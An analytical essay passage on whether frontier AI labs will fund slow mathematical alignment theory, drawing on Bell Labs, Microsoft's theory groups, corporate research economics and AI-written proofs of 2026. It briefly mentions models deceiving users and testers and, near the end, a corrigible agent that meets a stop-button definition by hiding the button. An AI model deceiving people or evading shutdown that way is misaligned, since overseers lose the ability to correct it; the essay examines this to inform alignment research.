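The evidence about Google is older and covers the whole company. Victor reported in *10,000 Google Employees Could Be Rated as Low Performers* that Google had asked managers to put about 6% of employees in the lowest category for their impact on the business, up from 2%. Managers could use the ratings to withhold bonuses and shares. Matousek reported in *Google, Meta Struggle to Figure Out Employee Reviews* that Google had cut formal reviews from two a year to one but had asked managers to hold and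 record a conversation every quarter. A theorist at Google DeepMind would have reason to worry about a rating based on business impact, but neither report shows that DeepMind rated its researchers this way.

None of the three labs has published detailed criteria for promoting researchers, so outsiders can't tell how much results on current models count. It would help to have accounts from theorists who had been through several reviews, and to know whether theorists and experimenters who joined at the same level had similar pay and responsibility five years later. The most prominent complaints so far came from Tworek and Leike, who both wanted to do experiments. It is plausible that labs promote people for results on current models, and economic theory explains what harm that would do, but there is still little direct evidence that it happens.

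### Whether wealth frees researchers to take risks

Lab researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and some have enough money to retire. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* reported in July 2025 that Meta had recruited top OpenAI researchers with packages reportedly worth nine figures, and that Chen had indicated OpenAI was rethinking its own pay. A failed project would not threaten the finances of someone that wealthy. Their wealth might have the same effect as the compensation in the lemonade experiment, or as tenure in the grant survey.

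Tworek's view that high pay makes people afraid to risk their jobs could be right about the same researchers earlier in their employment. Companies commonly hand over shares gradually, and employees who leave lose the shares they haven't yet received. A researcher with $8 million in shares that arrive evenly over four years would lose $6 million if dismissed after the first year. After the fourth year, the researcher would own all the shares and have much less to fear, so high pay could then encourage boldness, at least until the company grants more shares.

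Shares that take years to vest look like the long-term rewards Manso recommends, but they reward the success of the whole company. A researcher who proved an important theorem about corrigible agents might not affect the share price at all, but would still get richer if colleagues raised it by improving the next model. A researcher made wealthy by shares could still pursue theory out of curiosity or concern. In that respect, shares resemble the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment, where people paid a fixed wage explored more than people paid a share of all profits, but not very systematically.

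Manso's contract also requires enough time to reward long-term success. Chen says little time remains for big new research bets before models can do self-sustained research. Researchers who agree have little reason to start a ten-year project, however large a reward the company promises.

### Managers who can judge taste

Chen says many research managers at OpenAI did some of its best research. They may therefore recognize promising work before it produces results. He says some researchers have impact by implementing a clear idea before anyone else does, and others by bringing moonshots that seem almost too crazy but turn out to be convincing. He also says failed bets can produce valuable write-ups. His account is the best evidence against the idea that OpenAI rewards only measured results, although he is the executive in charge of the research.

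Managers like these could give a theorist the kind of subjective judgment that Holmström thought innovators need, but their opinions may have little influence outside their own teams. Companies often calibrate ratings by having managers compare them, so that everyone applies roughly the same standard, and Anthropic's advertisement includes calibration among its review practices. In a calibration meeting, one manager might report that a researcher halved the rate at which a model deceives users. Another might say that a theorist has excellent taste and has learned why two definitions of corrigibility fail. The theorist's work may be more valuable, but the other managers can check the deception result much more easily.

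Taste also doesn't transfer reliably between subjects. Someone who has spent ten years training neural networks may have good judgment about which experiment to run next but little about whether a theory of agency is promising. OpenAI has managers who know a lot of mathematics, but a theorist also needs a manager who has thought hard about the theorist's own subject. If nobody senior at a lab has done so, promoting its best researchers to management won't help the theorist much.

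## When companies have supported slow mathematics

Claude Shannon is the obvious example of someone who did slow mathematics at a company. He spent about eight years working out a mathematical theory of communication while employed at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He published it in the company's journal in 1948, and nearly all digital communication now relies on it. But his managers had less to do with the theory than people might assume from its fame.

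### Claude Shannon at Bell Labs

Bell Labs had a mathematics department when few companies employed even one mathematician. Thornton Fry, who built it up, ran it largely as a consulting service. The mathematicians helped engineers solve problems about circuits, cables and telephone traffic, so even a very theoretical member of the department had useful work to show. The company had also long been interested in Shannon's subject. In the 1920s, Harry Nyquist of AT&T and Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs published early attempts to measure how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry.

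Shannon was easy to hire because his 1937 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had shown that engineers could use algebra to design circuits of electrical switches, and telephone exchanges were full of such switches. *The Labs*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, dates his first sketches on telegraphs, telephones, radio and television to his years as a doctoral student, so he had begun work on the problem before he was hired.

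Shannon joined the staff during the wartime expansion, when, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Man in a Hurry*, an excerpt from the same biography, the workforce grew from 4,600 to more than 9,000 in a few years and took on more than 1,000 military projects. He worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns and on encrypting the telephone line between Roosevelt and Churchill, and much of this bored him. He developed his theory at night in his apartment, and later said that his own research "was not considered first priority work". He told very few colleagues about it, and his friend John Pierce said that the paper "came as a bomb" when it appeared.

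| Years | Shannon's theory | What a manager could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | First sketches, at MIT | A thesis with clear uses in telephone exchanges |
| 1941–44 | Most of the work, done at night | War work on gunnery and secret telephony |
| 1945 | Many of the ideas appear in a secret report on cryptography | The report, for the few people with clearance |
| 1948 | Publication in two parts | The whole theory |

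The central theorem shows why an early review would have been difficult. Suppose a line randomly flips 11% of the binary digits, or bits, that pass through it. An engineer can send every bit three times and let the majority decide, which cuts the error rate to about 3.4%. More repetition cuts it further, but the useful speed of the line then falls towards zero. Engineers thought they had to live with this trade-off. Shannon measured the uncertainty of a random source by

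H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible outcome. For an 11% chance of a flip, H is about 0.5. He proved that such a line has a capacity of 1 − H, or about half a bit of message for every bit sent, and that at any rate below this some code makes errors as rare as anyone likes. The proof does not produce a practical code, and engineers took decades to find codes that came close to the limit. Someone who wanted a working device in 1948 would have been disappointed.

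A manager who reviewed Shannon in 1944 would have seen a good applied mathematician who did useful war work and had no theory. The theory was Shannon's own project, so no manager had to be patient with it, and it never had a row in anything like OpenAI's spreadsheet. The case shows that great slow mathematics can develop inside a company, but not that the company's managers knew how to choose it. Shannon also had to be willing to give up his nights. A woman he dated at the time said she thought the day job made him sick, because he was so interested in pursuing his own work.

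The mathematics department did help Shannon, mainly by tolerating him. Brockway McMillan, a colleague, thought Shannon would not have succeeded in any other department, since he kept to himself and often reasoned faster than others could follow. Elsewhere in the Labs, researchers had to ask to pursue their own interests. Clinton Davisson showed in 1927 that electrons can behave as waves, which won him a Nobel Prize, but his assigned research had grown out of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* says he had to persuade his managers to let him follow his curiosity, because no policy gave him freedom of research.

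### Why AT&T could afford it

AT&T controlled the telephone system in most of the United States until an antitrust case broke it up in January 1984. Regulators set its charges and generally let it recover the cost of research from its customers, so Bell Labs' budget didn't depend on beating a competitor in any given year. AT&T also made its own equipment, laid its own cables and ran the network, and expected to keep doing so for decades, so it could use a better alloy, a better switch or a theorem about noise. AT&T lost little if another company read the theorem too, because that company could not take its telephone customers.

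Companies also did basic research that universities neglected. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, used data on firms from the 1920s and 1930s to study why some began to do basic science. Inventions increasingly relied on science, but American universities lagged behind both Europe and the research frontier. Firms whose work depended on the neglected disciplines were the most likely to do the research themselves, especially if they were large and had few competitors, and they seem to have benefited from it.

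Bell Labs' later history suggests that these conditions mattered. After the breakup, AT&T faced competition, and in 1996 it spun off most of the Labs into Lucent, an equipment maker. By 2008, Lucent's successor had given up basic physics research. The Labs had kept its name and reputation but no longer had a monopoly to pay for the research. The telephone industry changed in many other ways over those years, so the sequence is only suggestive.

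### Microsoft's theory groups

Microsoft, a more recent case, supported mathematics openly. In 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, its chief technology officer, recruited the mathematical physicists Jennifer Chayes and Christian Borgs to set up a theory group. Chayes studied phase transitions, such as water freezing, and problems that computers cannot solve efficiently. According to Microsoft (2010), soon after arriving she told Bill Gates that her research would not benefit the company for a century. About twelve years later, she wrote to him that she had been wrong by a factor of ten.

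By 2007 the group had 20 people, including postdoctoral researchers and academics on sabbatical, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2007) compared its atmosphere to that of Bell Labs. Scientific American's *Graph Theory and Teatime* describes a proof by one member, Oded Schramm, that certain random shapes keep the same statistical properties when distorted. Microsoft's managers could not have expected to use this work in a product, but Chayes predicted that in 100 years people would still be studying the branch of mathematics Schramm had created.

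Chayes's forecast and its correction also show how hard it is to predict when research will become useful. If the leading expert on a piece of research can be wrong by a factor of ten, a research manager with ten minutes to consider it won't do better. The error could just as easily have been in the other direction.

### Nearly thirty years on a topological computer

Michael Freedman joined the theory group the same year. He had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, for work in topology, which studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. According to KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara, Myhrvold offered him a job after hearing him speak and let him work on more or less whatever he wanted. Microsoft says his job was to keep doing mathematics with "no strings attached".

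Like Shannon, Freedman already had his idea when he arrived. In 1988 he had attended a Harvard seminar on a paper by the physicist Edward Witten about the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps tell knots apart. Mathematicians had just shown that the polynomial is hard to compute. Witten's paper implied that the right physical experiment would in effect compute it, so Freedman concluded that there must be a kind of computer nobody had thought of. Everyone he asked was discouraging, and one person told him that no material behaved as Witten's equations required. He returned to the idea in 1996, when a magazine article described a physical system that might behave that way.

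The computer would store information in the way certain particle-like states wind around one another. A small disturbance can move a state without changing how it winds, so the information should survive noise that would corrupt it in other quantum computers. In the early 2000s, Freedman and his collaborators proved that winding such states in suitable ways could perform any quantum computation. Around 2005, Craig Mundie, then one of Microsoft's most senior executives, backed an attempt to build the computer, and Freedman set up a laboratory in Santa Barbara.

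The machine is still in dispute. In 2021, Microsoft's researchers retracted a prominent paper after outside experts pointed out that flaws in the material could have produced their data. On June 2, 2026, the company announced a chip called Majorana 2 and said it aimed to demonstrate practical quantum computing by 2029. Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, reported that the new qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, supposedly lasts between 20 seconds and a minute, and that outside physicists doubted it had ever worked. Three weeks later, *Nature* published a critique in which the physicist Henry Legg argued that the supposed signal might be noise.

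Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's hardware work, defends the company in Howlett's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*. He says that DARPA, the American defence research agency, examined both public and unpublished results and then moved Microsoft into the final phase of a programme that tests quantum computers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet*, reports that the agency will also get access to the hardware at a new centre in Maryland.

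Microsoft has thus paid for Freedman's programme, which began as pure mathematics, for 29 years, through a retraction and several changes of leadership. This refutes the claim that companies can't support slow mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that they should. The mathematics was sound, but it is still unclear whether any real material behaves as the theorems assume. Agent foundations could go wrong in the same way, by producing correct theorems about agents that no trained network resembles. Microsoft also paid for only a few mathematicians for about the first eight years. After that, it was funding an engineering project with prototypes to inspect and the prospect of a very valuable product.

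### A laboratory that closed in a day

Microsoft did not protect all its theorists. It opened a research lab in Silicon Valley in 2001. Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, reports that the lab had 50 researchers, 15 of them in a strong theory group. CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014) reports that the researchers learned on September 18, 2014 that the lab would close the next day, as part of a plan to cut 18,000 jobs across the company.

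The lab had been a good place for slow work. Omer Reingold, one of the theorists, wrote in Windows on Theory's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014) that for five years he had been free to follow his intellectual curiosity. It had also produced a theory of the kind that advocates of safety by design would like to have. Around 2005 Cynthia Dwork was beginning to work there on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for anyone whose data goes into a database. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

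Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so nobody can learn much about that person from the output. A statistician can meet the condition for a simple count by adding random noise of the right size. The US Census Bureau adopted the method for its 2020 census. Kosoy's agenda also puts the definition before the algorithm. But Dwork and her collaborators published the definition and a working procedure in one 2006 paper, so a manager would have found this theory much easier to support than a search for the right definition of an agent.

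Microsoft closed the lab anyway. An open letter from theorists, quoted in Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014), called its research "exceptional — indeed revolutionary" and asked why Microsoft could not have kept people employed until universities were hiring again. Shum replied for the company in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that he believed in fundamental research but that technology businesses must constantly adapt to survive. The computer scientist Matt Welsh (2014) was less sympathetic than the theorists. He counted about 75 affected researchers in an organisation of more than 1,000, and thought people should learn something from how few companies are willing to fund long-term research.

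The theorists' building was one of the places where Microsoft cut jobs, apparently not because the company had found their work wanting. Long projects are more exposed to such decisions because there are more years in which one can be made. If a lab has a 5% chance of closing in any year, a two-year project has a 90% chance of finishing before that happens, and a fifteen-year project has a 46% chance. Better project reviews would not change those odds, but a contract or an endowment that the company cannot cancel would give a theorist more protection.

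### How free industrial scientists are

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether scientists and companies suit each other. William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) describes a conflict between professional norms and company control. Scientists learn to choose their own problems, publish what they find and accept the judgment of other scientists. Managers want to choose the problems, keep some results secret and judge the work themselves. The book also describes ways companies eased the conflict, such as promotion paths that gave scientists rank without making them managers. On this view, a theorist at a frontier lab would face constant conflict even if everyone there wished them well.

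Steven Shapin's *The Scientific Life* (2008) argues that academic critics imagined much of this conflict. According to Smith's review of the book, *It's like getting married* (2009), Shapin contrasts the academics' view with that of the people who ran industrial laboratories. His main example is Kenneth Mees, who directed research at Eastman Kodak from 1912 to 1955 and held that "the best way to plan science is not to". Few industrial scientists said that teamwork or company goals made them unhappy. Many academics, meanwhile, had heavy teaching loads, constant grant applications and pressure to publish.

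Smith accepts much of this but thinks Shapin trusts the managers too much, because a research director's description of how little he interferes has no more authority than a sociologist's description of the system. She also notes that Shapin writes vividly about small start-ups on the Pacific coast and hardly at all about research departments at large pesticide manufacturers. A reviewer in Physics Today found it quite reasonable to build the account on the views of people who live the scientific life. Those views are a sensible place to start, but inside a company they come from the scientists who took the job and stayed. Scientists who cared most about choosing their own problems may never have applied.

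The same difficulty affects the conflicting accounts of OpenAI from Chen and former employees. Even Shapin, by Smith's account, concludes that industry tolerates uncertainty much less than universities do, because a company must commit large sums before it knows the outcome. He thinks companies compensate by avoiding too much control. His view supports the moderate workflow claim, that companies are reluctant to do slow work, more than the strong one.

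### Why many companies cut back

Bell Labs and Microsoft's theory groups are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. For every Shannon there may have been a hundred company mathematicians whose private theories came to nothing and went unrecorded. Any estimate of what such freedom is worth should include the cost of employing them. The famous cases could also lead us to underestimate its worth, because a sound theory that a manager stopped in its second year leaves no record either. These cases show that such support can succeed, but estimating how often it does would require data on many companies.

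Economists had predicted that such support would be uncommon. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies will do too little basic research, because the benefits are uncertain, arrive late and go partly to others. He expected exceptions among companies with a broad range of technologies, because wherever their research leads, "the results are likely to be of value to the sponsoring firm". In 1990 Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies spend their own money on basic research at all. He answered partly that it sometimes yields something valuable, and partly that a company needs its own scientists to understand and use what universities discover.

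By the 1980s many large American companies found these reasons less persuasive. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched 452,297 scientific papers from 1980 to 2006 to more than 4,000 listed companies. Among companies that published at all, the number of papers fell by about 20% per decade, after allowing for differences between companies. Among those already publishing in the early 1980s, the fall was about 25%, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14 over a decade. The number of papers in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while the number in the least influential barely declined.

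IBM's annual paper count rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992, then fell to 602 in 2006. Its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626 between 1992 and 2006. In 1989, IBM had changed its reward system so that scientists had to earn between 25% and 50% of their points through patents. Its minor technical disclosures then fell sharply, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict. But Arora and colleagues think such a change would mostly affect applied papers, whereas the general decline was steepest in the best science.

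Arora and colleagues considered whether research had become more expensive or less rewarding for the companies that paid for it. If it had only become more expensive, investors should have valued a company's existing scientific capability more, since it would cost more to replace. Instead, investors valued it less, while the value of patents held up. Companies' inventions also relied on science as much as before. The most likely explanation is that science stayed useful but companies gained less by doing it themselves, perhaps because they could buy inventions from start-ups and license them from universities. Impatient investors may have contributed, but the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers also couldn't completely rule out that companies were doing research and keeping it secret.

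Leakage to rivals is another possible cause. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 company papers from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. In their model, a company should expand its research until

−d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) + (∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) = γ

Here r₀ is the company's research and γ is the cost of a little more of it. The first term is what the extra research saves the company in developing its own inventions, where d₀ is the amount it develops and φ is the cost per unit. The second term, which is normally negative, multiplies the extra inventing that the research lets a rival do, d₁, by the effect on the company's profit, Π₀. In a hypothetical example, research that costs $1 million and saves $1.5 million is worth doing for a monopoly, but if it also helps a rival take $700,000 of profit, the company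 loses $200,000 overall.

In a 2020 draft of the paper, Arora and colleagues estimate that when a rival's patent cites a company's research, about 0.63 citations from the company's own patents offset the loss in its market value. Companies also published more when their own patents used their science and less when rivals' patents did. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents cited rivals' science about as often as the company's own in 1990, and twice as often by 2015. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is the standard example of research benefiting other companies, because Apple and Microsoft profited from the graphical interface it developed. But the centre's laser printer earned enough to cover what Xerox had spent on the centre, at least for a time.

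For mathematical alignment research, the first term in the equation is probably the bigger problem. A good theory of corrigible agents would save a lab nothing until someone could apply it to a trained network. The lab might lose little if it published the theory and a rival used it, and if it sincerely feared an AI catastrophe, it should be pleased. If a nonprofit such as ARC will publish the result anyway, a lab has even less reason to pay for it, though by Rosenberg's argument it would still want a few people who could understand it.

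### Frontier labs under Bell's conditions

AT&T's monopoly is the condition that frontier labs most clearly lack. AT&T's managers had no peacetime equivalent of OpenAI's code red.

Frontier labs can easily afford a few theorists, but AT&T also offered predictable support. Microsoft was highly profitable when it closed its Silicon Valley lab in 2014, so a company's wealth doesn't guarantee that it will keep funding research.

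The labs seem to meet Nelson's condition only in part. People use their models for almost everything, so an idea that improves the models can pay off in many markets. But their technology is narrow, since nearly all of it depends on training large neural networks of similar design. AT&T could profit from discoveries in metals, electronics or mathematics, while a theorem about idealized agents helps a frontier lab only if it has implications for these networks. Google has the broadest base of the three because it also has chips, phones and data centres.

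One of the conditions that led American companies to do their own science between the wars does still hold. Universities had neglected the subjects those companies needed, and they have largely neglected the mathematics of agents too. A lab that thought it would need a theory of agents could not count on academics to supply it. Most labs have nevertheless done little of this work. They may not expect to need it, as the quality explanation would predict, or their competitors may leave them no time to think about it.

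Labs can also give mathematicians a useful day job, as Shannon had, since a good mathematician can help train models and work on a theory in the evenings. But that job pays far better than wartime gunnery work did and may be more interesting, so fewer people may want to spend their evenings on theory. A theorist would also need eight years, as Shannon did, so one who started now would finish at the end of 2034. Chen already thinks little time remains for big new research bets.

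## Which stages of research companies do themselves, and what AI-written proofs change

A company that won't spend eight years on a theory can still use one if somebody else does the early work. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, worked out when companies should leave that work to universities. Unlike Nelson, they didn't assume that some of the benefits go to others. In their model, a company can own an idea at any stage, but universities should still often do the early stages. They argue that this is because scientists like choosing what to work on and will accept lower pay to do so.

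In their model, a line of research has several stages, and it produces something to sell only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, scientists can do practical work, which succeeds with probability p, or other work, which never advances the line but may interest them more. They prefer the practical work with probability α, and nobody knows which they will prefer until they have studied the problem. A university lets them choose and pays R, the least they would accept in any job. A company makes them do the practical work. With probability 1 − α they would have preferred the other work, and having to do the practical work is then as bad for them as losing z in wages, so the company must pay R + (1 − α)z.

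Let Π be the value of getting to the next stage. A company's expected gain from the current stage is pΠ − R − (1 − α)z, and a university's is αpΠ − R. The company does better when

pΠ > z

R drops out because both employers pay it. α drops out too, because the university loses output only when its scientists would rather do something else, and the company pays extra for exactly those cases. Early in a line, many stages can still fail, so Π is small and letting people choose is cheaper. Π grows with each success, until control is worth paying for. Aghion and colleagues prove that a line should never go back from a company to a university, even if some late stages are much harder than the early ones.

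### A four-stage example

As an invented example, suppose a line of research has four stages, practical work succeeds half the time, and the finished product is worth $110 million. A university team costs $1 million per stage. Scientists prefer the practical work 80% of the time, and a team would need $20 million to make up for having to do work it likes less. A company that requires the practical work has to cover the other 20% of cases, so it pays $1 million + 0.2 × $20 million, or $5 million per stage.

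| Stage ($ million) | Value of success | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 110 | 50 | 43 | Company |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 19 | Company |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 7 | University |
| 1 | 7 | −1.5 | 1.8 | University |

The calculation starts at stage 4 and works backwards, and the better result at each stage becomes the value of success at the stage before. Half the value of success is more than $20 million at stages 3 and 4 but less at stages 1 and 2, so a company should take over the line of research after stage 2. A company that had to do all four stages would lose $2.5 million on average, so it would never start.

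The fivefold difference in cost is much larger than the pay difference economists have measured. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. They think this understates the difference, because some scientists would refuse a company job at any salary and so never appear in the data. People in agent foundations who object to frontier labs on principle may do the same. Labs also pay far more than universities because they compete with each other for staff, so a year of theory there is expensive regardless of how much the theorist values freedom.

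The work that scientists prefer might also open new lines of research. If it had a 10% chance of opening lines worth $100 million in total, the threshold in the example would rise from $20 million to $30 million, and stage 3 would belong in a university too. A company ignores new lines that are too far from a product to be worth starting at company wages. For example, a lab researcher trying to stop a model from deceiving its testers might notice that nobody has a good definition of deception. On this account, the lab would want the model fixed and would leave the definition to somebody else.

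Some companies do let researchers choose what to work on. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which reportedly gave certain employees a day a week for their own interests. In an extension of the model, a manager has to spend effort to learn enough about a project to overrule the scientist, and has more reason to do so as the project gets closer to paying off. The company can't credibly promise to stay out. So a lab might leave a theorist alone while the theory looks useless, then start giving instructions as soon as it looks promising. University administrators have less to gain from interfering. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a follow-up by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applies the model to mouse genetics, where it predicts that private researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

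For safety research, the example's biggest omission is that a company counts only its own gain. If a theory of corrigible agents made a catastrophe less likely, most of the benefit would go to people who had paid nothing for it. Suppose the company in the example could keep only $30 million of the $110 million. It would gain $10 million from stage 4, break even on stage 3 and not do any earlier stage. Somebody else would have to pay for stage 3, although a company is still the best place to do it.

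The model also takes the chance of success as given, but the two explanations disagree about that chance. If practical work in the example succeeded one time in ten instead of one in two, the first three stages would lose money even at a university, and nobody should start. Someone who holds the quality explanation could say that agent foundations is in this situation. Nobody knows how many stages a theory of agency has left, either.

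### OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that in many useful kinds of inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI wanted independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any one organization's roadmap, partly in case today's dominant methods don't scale as expected.

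Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up. Suppose that in a year a lab researcher could either run ten good experiments or prove two good theorems, and an academic without access to frontier models could do one of either. The lab researcher is better at both, but gives up five experiments for each theorem, while the academic gives up only one. The lab should therefore run experiments and leave the theorems to the academic.

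The Alignment Project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. OpenAI's description adds cryptography and computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a computation requires. Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise it for seeking provable guarantees.

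UK AISI describes three of the projects. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that it hopes will be safe by design. One component proposes hypotheses, and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should be built to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

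All three use serious theory, but none is much like Altair's open-ended search for a definition. The Stanford team will test its method at a meaningful scale during the project. UK AISI judged every application partly on feasibility and actionability, and helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their execution plans and their explanations of how the work would make a difference. These are sensible requirements for public money, but they make it hard to fund someone who can't say what three years of thinking will produce, so some of the legibility filter has moved from the lab to the fund.

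The grant best fits the mildest version of the workflow claim, since OpenAI wrote that labs are not the best place for some of this research. It also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI considers all alignment theory worthless. But a company would pay outsiders for theory whether it had a sensible division of labour or a biased set of routines, and it might also do so for good publicity. The amount is also modest. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents. At $600 a day each, 500 researchers would spend $7.5 million in 25 days.

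A better test would be whether OpenAI uses what it has paid for. In the stage model, a company buys an idea once it becomes valuable enough, which assumes that someone at the company notices. OpenAI has no influence over which projects the fund selects, which protects the researchers' independence but also means that nobody at OpenAI had to read the proposals. The Stanford method would be fairly easy to adopt, because a training team could try it and measure the result. To use a theorem about agents, someone would first have to work out what its terms correspond to in a trained network. A lab that leaves all theory to outsiders may not employ anyone who understands both the theorem and the network.

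### The proofs of 2026

In the month of the grant, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems whose authors had already solved them (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). That summer it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each result in it settled or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000.

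On August 28 OpenAI began training another model. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6 the company released hundreds more results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

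Other labs have done similar work. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns functions closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Google has also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics, according to *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026).

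On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own within about four hours. The result compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids the two still differ only in their minus signs, but those signs allow short cuts for calculating the determinant. A computer can find the determinant of an n × n grid in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such short cut.

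Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant c, any calculation of the permanent by additions and multiplications needs at least about

exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed it, however large k is.

In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) reported for China's Science and Technology Daily that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust the prover, whether a person or a machine. They still have to check that the statement in Lean means what people think it means.

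Labs therefore put compute into difficult mathematics, some of it with no obvious commercial use. OpenAI says that it evaluates its models on open research problems during development, and a famous unsolved problem makes an excellent test because nobody can have trained a model on the answer. The result is also easy to recognise, since even a manager who understands nothing about permanents can see that Lean accepted the proof. The legibility filter favours well-known, precisely stated problems with machine-checkable proofs, so it doesn't exclude mathematics as such, but nobody has stated the central problem of agent foundations that precisely.

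### How cheap proofs change the division of labour

In the stage model, companies are at a disadvantage in the early stages because scientists demand extra pay to give up their freedom, which AI agents don't. Suppose agents could do stages 2 to 4 of the earlier example at negligible cost, with the same chance of success. A company would then gain $55 million from stage 4, $27.5 million from stage 3 and $13.75 million from stage 2. If stage 1 still needed people, the company would gain $1.9 million from it instead of losing money. A university would still do stage 1 better, gaining $4.5 million, but the company would no longer have a financial reason to refuse to do it.

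AI-written proofs should thus make early theoretical work more attractive to labs, because turning a definition into something usable takes less labor. They also weaken OpenAI's statement about comparative advantage. In the summer of 2026, a lab with an unreleased model could prove things that outsiders with public models could not. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a problem he had left open in 2016. He tried GPT-5.5 on it, but the model made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a solution.

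But this lead may not last long. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. They say the public model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual involvement, and that they then verified and simplified the argument. OpenAI has also announced free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. If the cost stays near $200 per solved problem, a theorist with one of the Alignment Project's smallest grants could afford many attempts, even if most fail.

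The VP ≠ VNP proofs also suggest that slow mathematical programmes risk being overtaken. Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory programme had been working on a closely related question for years, and Aaronson points out that neither proof uses it. A manager who had declined to fund that programme and waited for better tools would have got the theorem anyway. Lab managers could reason the same way about alignment theory, and Pachocki's remarks on how much research models now do are already close to that reasoning. The comparison is limited, though, because Valiant had defined VP and VNP in the 1970s, and without those definitions nobody could have asked a model to prove anything about them.

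### Definitions are harder to check than proofs

Suppose a theorist defines a corrigible agent as one that always stops when its operator presses a button. An agent that hides the button meets this definition. Lean will accept a valid proof that the agent is corrigible under this definition, but the proof doesn't make the agent any safer.

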